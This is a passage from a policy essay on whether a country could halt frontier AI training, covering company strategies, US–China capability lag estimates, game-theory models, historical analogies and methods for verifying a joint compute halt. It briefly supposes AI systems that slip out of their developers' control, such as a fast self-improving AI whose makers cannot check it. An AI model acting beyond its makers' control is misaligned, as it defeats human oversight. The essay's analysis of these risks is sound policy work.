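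These people should not be counted as supporters of a clampdown. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and most signatories appear to want a slowdown that binds competitors at the same time, that outsiders can verify, and that accountable governments can loosen. A ruler who stopped one country's laboratories by decree would not meet any of these conditions.

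Still, these views might reduce resistance to a clampdown. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, described colleagues who feel trapped in a race, because if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". A ban on everyone in the country removes much of that reason to continue. Some researchers would comply more readily if the ruler presented the order as a safety measure, at least as long as he did not exempt his own laboratory. He could also take over systems built for a negotiated slowdown, such as chip registers and inspections of training records.

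### What companies can do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting even though all would gain from cooperating. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Companies that try to resist a government face the same problem. In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter warning that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the ban on Anthropic, and Google reached one later. But in 2018, Google let a contract to analyse drone footage lapse after thousands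 of its employees protested. Staff protests appear to have less effect when officials can turn to another supplier.

**Lobbying** is the cheapest response. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a law the company proposed in June 2026, which would require frontier developers to test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. Companies also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Such spending is useful while legislators can restrain the president. Under an autocrat, companies would instead compete for the ruler's favour, giving each a reason to inform on the others.

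**Suing** is slow. Anthropic waited about six months for its court victory over the Pentagon in California. A company can survive that long without military customers, but an order closing its data centres could ruin it before a judge ruled. Companies will also hesitate to sue officials whose approval they need for their next model. Where courts do what the ruler wants, suing would mostly identify the company as an opponent.

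**Moving abroad** works best before the government starts paying attention. The AI company Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. The Chinese government still ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China while it investigated. Moving would be even harder for an American frontier company. It could register in another country within days, but it would need foreign data centres with enough power and chips, and the US government could use export controls to stop it from sending its model weights abroad. Moving would be easier for companies that already rent large data centres abroad.

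Companies mostly **bargained** in 2026, as when Anthropic promised to cooperate on future releases to get its models back. A bargain keeps a company's staff and chips together, and the company has a lot to offer a ruler who wants AI. Bargaining makes prohibition less likely and state capture easier, since a company that fears closure may agree to terms it would have fought in court a year earlier. A ruler who wanted no AI at all would have little reason to accept a bargain.

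## Would a country that stopped alone fall behind?

A ruler who got every researcher and company at home to obey would still control only one country. Sceptics expect its rivals to carry on and overtake it. Suppose a country leads its nearest rival by *L* months and halts for *H* months, while the rival keeps up its usual pace. The rival draws level after *L* months and spends the rest of the halt pulling ahead, so:

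lag at the end of the halt = *H* − *L* months

A negative result means the country still leads. People who make this argument usually add that such a lag would make the country lose its security or its prosperity, but that is a separate claim that the arithmetic does not support.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many standard tests into one score. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025.

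The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the gap at about eight months in spring 2026. It treated AI models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models from their results on 16 sets of tasks, then fitted trend lines to the best ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared to match American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate because its tests included unpublished tasks, which developers cannot tune their models to pass, although CAISI is a government body judging a foreign competitor. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the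 AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

More recent estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026) cites an Epoch comparison that put China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

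Reports of a much smaller gap usually measure it in scores rather than time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A small difference in scores can correspond to many months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores only 5.5% higher than GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier.

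People often confuse the gap between open-weight and closed models with the gap between Chinese and American ones, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of a few of its own. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points. On cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

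Epoch's two figures for 2026 do not quite fit together. Its index rises by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a rise of 8 points would normally take more than six months. The likely reason for the mismatch is that scores jump when new models are released. An open-weight model may match a closed one from four months ago and still be far below one released last week. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag in months depends on whether the analyst compares a model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them.

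In the lag calculation, *L* is the US–China gap, and seven months is a reasonable value. Once a halt ends, the gap between open and closed models indicates how far behind a country would be if it restarted from models that others had published.

### The price of a one-year halt

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of February 2025, scores 142.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a year later, scores 156.6. A country that halted for a year would give up about 15 points of progress. It would lose less ground to its rivals if it started ahead of them than if it started behind.

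| Length of halt | If the United States halts alone | If China halts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month ahead (about 1 point) | 13 months behind (15–16 points) |
| 1 year | 5 months behind (about 6 points) | 19 months behind (22–24 points) |
| 2 years | 17 months behind (20–21 points) | 31 months behind (36–39 points) |
| 5 years | 53 months behind (62–66 points) | 67 months behind (78–84 points) |

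The table assumes a seven-month American lead. If the lead were four months, the United States would end a one-year halt eight months behind; if it were nine months, it would end three months behind. The five-year figures are illustrative, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. A country without frontier developers has no lead to lose, so a ban on frontier training there would leave its position almost unchanged.

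Rankings change even faster than these figures suggest. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### What would change the arithmetic

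Rivals might slow down if the United States stopped. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the accusation is right, an American halt would leave Chinese developers with nothing new to copy once they had caught up. If their progress then fell to half its usual speed, a one-year halt would leave the United States only two and a half months behind, measured at today's pace.

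Some recent evidence suggests that copying matters. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling as a result. But the American government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for that reason. It is too early to tell how much of any slowdown comes from each cause.

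A country that stopped could also catch up by adopting what others had published. If good open-weight models were available after a five-year halt, an American developer could download one and be a few months behind on the first day, without repeating 53 months of work. But the four-month gap comes from a period when the leaders kept their models closed and their challengers gave theirs away. Chinese companies might stop publishing their models if they took the lead. Developers who downloaded a finished model would also still have to learn how to build the next one.

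Having to rebuild after the halt would lengthen the lag, because researchers would have left or gone into other work and chip-makers would have sold their newest products to other buyers. If the country needed six months to rebuild before it could train at the frontier again, a one-year halt would leave it 11 months behind instead of five. An American halt might also help America's rivals directly, because Nvidia would lose its largest customers and lobby hard for permission to sell abroad the chips they would have bought.

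AI that speeds up AI research could do more damage than any of these. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers say their models already accelerate their own research, though these are self-reports. If a rival's progress doubled in speed once it caught up, a one-year halt would leave the United States ten months behind at today's pace, or about 12 points. The gap would also keep growing after the halt ended, because the rival would have better AI to help build its next model. If research really is speeding up in this way, a halt of a given length sets a country back further the later it starts.

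### The choice as a game

Whether a ruler would accept such a lag depends on what they expect the rival to do. Game theorists study such problems by scoring how much each side values each outcome. In the table, country A's score comes first.

| What the countries do | If racing alone is worth 4 | If racing alone is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B stops | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
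| A stops, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When racing alone is worth 4, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 they would each get if both stopped. AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma, and people who say a country has to keep racing usually have something like it in mind.

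Racing alone may be worth only 2 if the racer is likely to lose control of its own AI. A then prefers to stop if B stops, because stopping together is worth 3, but still prefers to race if B races. Both stopping and both racing are now stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they don't trust each other to stay.

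If A thinks that B will stop with probability *p*, then stopping is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better only when *p* is above one half. So even a ruler who fears losing control of AI has a good reason to race if the rival probably will, which is why proposals for joint halts emphasize verification so heavily.

If AI is dangerous enough, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. When a country racing alone gets 4 if it keeps control and 0 if it does not, and the other payoffs stay the same, this happens once the chance of losing control exceeds 25%, the level at which racing alone is worth 3. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, worked through a similar case in which a country loses 1 unit by building AI, a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. With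 her numbers, racing is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. In between, each country should do whatever the other does.

Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, so the thresholds aren't estimates. She argues that people who describe AI as an arms race usually assume a low risk of disaster without defending that assumption. In her more detailed model, each side could divide its effort between capability and safety. In one case, the rival put all its effort into capability, AI had only a 7% chance of destroying everyone if nobody had made it safe, and safety work was half as useful to the rival as to the side that did it. The other side's best choice was still to work only on safety, even though this guaranteed losing the race, because it made the rival's victory much less dangerous.

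Which game the leaders are playing depends on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so to him racing alone looks like the outcome worth 4. Chinese officials have listed loss of control among AI's risks but promote the technology anyway. They may think the risk is small, or they may think it is large but expect the Americans to race regardless.

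The choice also depends on what the person making it stands to gain or lose. A dictator who fears a coup more than a foreign army may put a high value on stopping alone, even if the country suffers for it, and rulers have made that kind of choice before.

### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was a leading country in genetics. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize, moved there to work in 1933. Lysenko, the agronomist who later had genetics banned, made his name in the same period by claiming that farmers could raise harvests by chilling and soaking seeds, and that plants would pass the resulting changes on to their offspring. Breeders needed years to produce a better variety of wheat, but Lysenko promised results within a season or two, which appealed to officials facing food shortages.

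Lysenko's rise took about fifteen years. He became head of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's best-known plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Around 3,000 biologists are usually thought to have lost their posts after the ban on genetics in August 1948. Soviet leaders heard little about the harm to farming because farm managers who reported that Lysenko's methods had failed risked accusations of sabotage.

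The damage is clearest in maize. American farmers planted hybrid varieties, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, on about 1% of their maize land in 1933 and more than 95% by 1960. Average yields more than doubled in that time, though fertiliser and machinery helped. Lysenko opposed the inbreeding that hybrids require, and Soviet farms adopted hybrids on a large scale only from the mid-1950s, partly with seed bought from Iowa. The total loss is much harder to estimate because collectivisation, war and drought were also ruining Soviet harvests.

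Lysenko lost his institute in 1965, 17 years after the ban. By then foreign scientists had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code. Some Soviet geneticists had kept working under the protection of physicists, who needed to know what radiation did to living things, so recovery did not have to start from nothing. It was still slow, because a generation of students had learned the wrong biology.

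None of this made the Soviet Union militarily weak. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957, both during the ban. Soviet leaders saw the lag in genetics as a military problem only in the early 1970s, when they started a secret programme to bring modern molecular biology to their biological weapons. They could wait that long because genetics had little military use in the 1950s. AI already helps armies choose targets and break into computers, so a ruler who stopped it would feel the loss sooner.

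### Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the other standard example of a country that turned away from foreign technology and suffered for it. Between 1633 and 1639 the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, forbade their subjects to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and only on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. In 1853 an American naval squadron under Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns that Japan could not match. Within five years the shogun's government had signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from trial in Japanese courts, and in 1868 it fell.

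Historians have rejected much of this story. Ronald Toby showed in the 1980s that the shoguns conducted active diplomacy with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki throughout the period. A Japanese scholar coined the word *sakoku*, or "closed country", only in 1801, while translating a European book. The shoguns were mainly trying to keep out Christianity and to stop regional lords from growing rich on foreign trade. They had no general policy against technology, and in 1720 they relaxed the ban on Western books.

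Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan famous as a country that had abandoned firearms. Specialists objected that Japanese gunsmiths kept making guns and that villagers used them widely to protect crops from animals. Japanese guns stopped improving mostly because the country had no major war for two centuries after 1638.

Japan fell far behind Europe in ships and artillery during its isolation, but suffered little for it for two hundred years because Europe was far away and its technology changed slowly until the industrial revolution. Once steamships could reach Japan easily, the lag mattered within a few years. Japan then caught up faster than it had fallen behind. Before Perry arrived, engineers in the domain of Saga were already following a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia. The Tokugawa family, which had chosen isolation,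 did not benefit from this recovery because it had lost power long before 1905.

### Are most technologies races?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander rejects the idea that a country must win at AI. He argues that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country now has it. He makes the same argument about cars, which Germans and Americans pioneered and the Japanese now make just as well, and about computers, whose most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

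Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons. A country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, and it can steal or copy what it lacks. Nuclear weapons were different, he argues, because a country either had them or did not, and there was no slightly worse bomb that could destroy half a city.

He makes an exception for an AI that could improve itself so fast that it compressed centuries of progress into a few days, because a six-month lead would then decide everything. But he thinks nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its makers wanted, so the winner would probably lose control along with everyone else. He therefore accuses some supporters of racing of inconsistency, because they dismiss fears about safety on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then refuse to slow down because AI will decide the future of the world. He adds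 that even if somebody did keep control, there would be so much wealth that it would hardly matter whether the winner was Xi Jinping or an American.

That last step requires a lot of trust in whoever wins. Rulers persecute people out of conviction as well as fear of being overthrown, so Alexander may be wrong that a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no motive for repression. If he is wrong, the losers could do nothing about it.

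Alexander's history is also disputed. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader replied that electricity, cars and computers were all races with winners. Other countries took decades to catch up, and the United States dominated car-making through two world wars. In the second, the German army still relied heavily on horses while the Americans had trucks. Others answered that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so inventing a better car earlier would not have saved it. On the whole, the exchange supports Alexander about inventions and his critic about industries, because building the first car made little difference to any country's security, while being able to build and fuel a million trucks made a great deal. AI's equivalent of the truck factories is probably data centres, which a country that stopped AI development could keep.

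The larger gap in Alexander's argument is that it misses a case between the two he considers. AI might speed up research enough for a leader to keep pulling away, but gradually enough for its makers to test each new model. A five-month lag would then grow to a year or more, without any sudden leap that put the leader's own control at risk. He doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself because computing power limits research, and it still does. But this middle case best supports the race argument, and the companies' reports about their own research make it harder to dismiss than when he wrote.

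### Technologies that countries left alone

Grace attacks a different assumption, that nobody can hold back a technology with great economic value. She lists cases in which concerns about safety or ethics have made research or use far slower than it could have been:

- American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
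- Many countries have restricted nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food.
- Researchers who first combined DNA from different species paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s, then agreed on rules for the rest.
- Hardly anyone has tried to clone humans or edit their genes before birth, though a country might gain a competitive advantage from it.
- Governments have barely explored geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate.

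She also mentions recreational drugs, several kinds of weapon, and research on human subjects. Even without opposition, people can be slow to pursue something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She also notes that very different countries often adopted similar limits without negotiating them.

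Others have extended the list. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection from AI Impacts, the research group Grace helped to found, values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more investigation.

The list shows that not every valuable technology is inevitable. It is weaker evidence on whether a country can safely stop while a rival continues, because in most of these cases the rival's work did not harm the country that stopped. A country that delayed a vaccine could buy it later. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while France kept dozens running. The closures may have raised German electricity bills, but they gave France no power over Germany. Human cloning is also weak evidence on this question, because hardly anyone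 continued with it.

Weapons are a fairer comparison. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet government joined the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States had in effect stopped alone, but it was no less safe, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its generals had never found much use for biological weapons. Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

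AI fails most of these tests. It is useful to both armies and almost every industry, and no other weapon would clearly make up for lacking it. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars from it, whereas most of the technologies on Grace's list met resistance before a large industry depended on them. A major power that stopped alone would therefore give up an exceptional amount. That would change if leaders came to see advanced AI as Nixon's advisers saw biological weapons, as more dangerous to have in the world than useful to own.

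### What a lag would cost

A lag in capability harms a country's security only if a rival can turn better models into military power before the country catches up. Armies usually take years to do this, because they have to buy equipment, retrain people and learn to trust new software. A nuclear power that was five months behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and one that was two years behind very probably could too. Either would be less safe if a rival's AI could find its submarines or disable its missiles, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

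A few months could matter most in hacking, since a model that finds software flaws is ready to use as soon as training ends. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited a July evaluation in which CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A country that had halted training could still defend itself with its existing models, which would find many of the same flaws, but it would have nothing to match a new attacking model that found flaws they could not. A ruler might therefore exempt cyber defence from a ban, which would also exempt a good deal of AI research.

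A country's income depends more on using AI than on leading its development. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and The Decoder suggests that many businesses may prefer a cheap model that is good enough to an expensive one that is slightly better. A country that stopped training but let its companies run existing or imported models would keep most of the economic benefits of AI for the first year or two.

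The people who build AI would lose much more. According to Business Today, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China. They invested most of that money on the assumption that models would keep improving. A halt would hurt construction firms, chip designers and pension funds straight away, even if no foreign model had overtaken the American ones.

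Britain, Germany and Japan are all well behind the United States in building frontier models, and none of them is defenceless or poor as a result. They can buy access to American models and rely on American protection. An autocracy on bad terms with the leading AI powers could count on neither, so the same lag would be far more dangerous for it.

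## Could rivals stop together without authoritarian rule?

A country that halts alone loses ground every month its rivals keep working. If the United States and China stop on the same day, a seven-month American lead stays at seven months for as long as the halt lasts. Neither government then has to fear the other's progress, if it believes the other has stopped.

An agreement to stop is less attractive to the country in second place, because it would be agreeing to stay there. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a similar freeze on AI if it expected the gap to widen, or if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than they minded coming second.

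Someone would also have to enforce a joint halt in every country that could build frontier models. Several writers think this would create an authoritarian government, possibly a worldwide one.

### Why some expect a police state

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) opposes a worldwide pause for two reasons. She doubts that governments could agree on one, because each would gain a great deal by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing development in secret. The ban on chemical weapons does not reassure her, since advanced AI would be far more useful than poison gas. Even if governments did impose a pause, she thinks enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe.

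Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who proposed the system of chip controls) has filled in the reasoning:

1. AI promises enormous wealth, so any country outside the ban would want to build it. Governments have failed even to close tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.
2. A lasting ban therefore needs an authority that can compel every country, perhaps by war.
3. Chips and methods keep improving. By one estimate, 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train a human-level model, and that much compute cost about $1 million in 2023.
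4. Once many people can afford such a run, the authority has to watch everyone with a powerful computer, and suppress research that most people regard as free speech.

Making chips scarce would only delay the last step. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and at that rate a tenfold price rise would be reversed in about seven to ten years. Matthew Barnett is unsure of his conclusion. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was imminent.

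The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from a more general starting point. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have done more good than harm, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, for example, states could survive only by watching people closely enough to stop the few who wanted to use one. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He does not say that governments should build this system, and he warns that a tyrant could take control of it. But he also thinks that a government that waited for a black ball to appear might act too late, because the system would take years to build.

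Bostrom proposes a different approach for technologies that only a few powerful states can use. Watching citizens does little to control these technologies, so governments need a way to hold one another to an agreement. Training frontier AI models belongs in this group today because it takes tens of thousands of chips. Surveillance neck tags would be needed only if a dangerous model became cheap enough for individuals to make.

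Another objection is that whoever controlled AI chips would hold great power over the economy, at a time when many democracies are weakening. It comes from someone who advised the American government on chip exports and who rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can guard it without knowing anything about the households that use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous ones while leaving everyone else's work private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

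This is a good reason to worry about officials who can decide which companies may compute. It is a less convincing reason to expect them to watch ordinary citizens. A few hundred large data centres hold most of the chips that matter for frontier training, and guarding those centres would reveal nothing about anyone's home computer. A lower limit would be more intrusive, but even the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips would not reach households.

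### Technologies that regulators stopped

Jeffrey Heninger replies to Belrose and Matthew Barnett in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no American nuclear plant begun after that year would be finished until 2023. Officials had forecast in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener would probably have guessed that the cause was a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build. Nuclear power supplied about 20% of the country's electricity, and other industries continued to innovate.

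Work on new reactor designs did not simply move abroad either. Heninger notes that countries still building reactors mostly use types developed before 1970. He thinks this is because new technology comes from a few places with the right mix of money, skill and law, and that another country rarely takes over when regulation crushes the industry in one of them. Copying a finished technology is much easier, but only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

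Heninger accepts that AI differs in some ways, since researchers can work remotely and send finished models over the internet. But the United States can already prosecute people who move abroad. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, moved himself and his business to the Bahamas but still stood trial in New York. Heninger also expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long halt, as money and talent go elsewhere.

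Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison because AI already has a second centre of invention in China, which would carry on if regulators stifled the American industry. Heninger's history is therefore much stronger evidence for a halt in both countries than in one alone. He also acknowledges the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which shows that a government can sign a ban and ignore it.

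### How little compute, and for how long?

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heninger says most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and reports that Matthew Barnett thinks ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long. They disagree about a halt of 1,000 years, which Barnett thinks would need something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer, because each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping.

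How long ordinary policing can work depends on how fast training gets cheaper. The chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days now cost close to $1 billion. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000, which a small company could pay, and they do a two-thousandth of the work. If the cost of the run falls by a factor of *g* each year, it comes within the small company's reach after

years = ln 2,000 ÷ ln *g*

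| How fast training gets cheaper | Years until $500,000 of chips is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, the low estimate for better methods before any ban | 7 |
| 32% more computing for the same money each year, with no better methods | 27 |
| 10% more each year | 80 |
| 1% more each year | About 760 |

The 32% comes from Belrose, who notes that the computing power of graphics chips per dollar doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. She expects chips to keep improving during a pause, because most proposals don't restrict them and they have many other uses.

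A government that wanted a halt of only ten or twenty years could probably manage with guards at large sites, as long as research slowed a good deal. For a halt of 1,000 years, it would have to hold all improvement below 0.8% a year. These calculations assume that the danger begins roughly at today's frontier. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and if it is a hundred times less than that, the police-state argument applies much sooner.

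### How governments could check each other

A government verifying a halt abroad lacks the powers it has at home. In the simplest method, each country declares its data centres and the chips in them, then lets foreign inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider this possible immediately, if the host country lets the inspectors in.

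Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest treating computing time like money in an audit. The data centre records every job, and inspectors confirm as many as they can. The owner passes if the unconfirmed remainder is too small for a forbidden run. With *N* chips, each able to do 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and a share *v* of the work confirmed, the test is

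*N* × 3.1 × 10²¹ × (1 − *v*) < the legal limit

With a limit of 10²⁶, a site with 50,000 chips passes once inspectors have confirmed about 36% of its work. Ten such sites could combine their unconfirmed time, so inspectors would have to confirm about 94% of the work across all of them. A stricter limit catches more dangerous models but leaves almost no room for unconfirmed work. With a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to confirm 99.4% of the work at even a single site.

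| Method | What it can establish | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | How many chips a known site holds, and whether they stay there | Yes, with access |
| Satellites and spies | Whether a large undeclared site exists | Yes, but satellites often miss small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything a member of staff knows | Yes, where staff dare to talk |
| Power meters and network monitors added to existing chips | Whether chips behave as declared, though not what they compute | Needs engineering |
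| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | Whether the work matches the declaration, without exposing the model | Research |
| A data centre that both sides build and guard | Whether a sensitive job gives the declared result when inspectors repeat it | Nobody has built one for this purpose |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree on whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought the checks could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others called them impossible. Some recent chips can already run a test on one country's model without revealing the model to the other, but the Board doubts this would withstand every attack a state could mount.

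Inspection also creates a security risk, because a rival could use the list of sites to choose targets. China would learn more from whistleblowers than the United States would, because American engineers can speak out more safely than Chinese ones.

### What the Soviet–American treaties had

Rivals have verified agreements before, and what they agreed to limit depended heavily on what they could detect. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three.

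The 1972 missile limits relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A frontier data centre is comparably hard to hide, which is encouraging for detection. But a six-year dispute over a secret training run would leave enough time to train several generations of models.

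The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles allowed much closer inspection. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, and Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections. The West learned the extent of the Soviet programme mainly after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

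Missiles differ from AI in several ways. They have no civilian use, so neither government had to ask its banks and hospitals to accept inspectors. Missiles also stayed the same size, whereas better training methods would shrink the computing cluster that inspectors have to find. Because both sides kept thousands of warheads, hiding fifty missiles would have gained a cheat almost nothing. But a country that secretly trained one much better model during a halt might gain a lot, especially if the model could speed up further research.

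The treaties also took time to negotiate, nine years in the case of the 1991 agreement on long-range weapons. Most verification methods for AI need years of development too, so governments that want the option of a joint halt would have to start work on these methods well before they agree to one.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are still far from a halt. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in wording. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump prefers that name for all AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue.

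Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American aims were to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it doesn't limit what anyone may train, and neither side could easily check whether a human had really made a decision.

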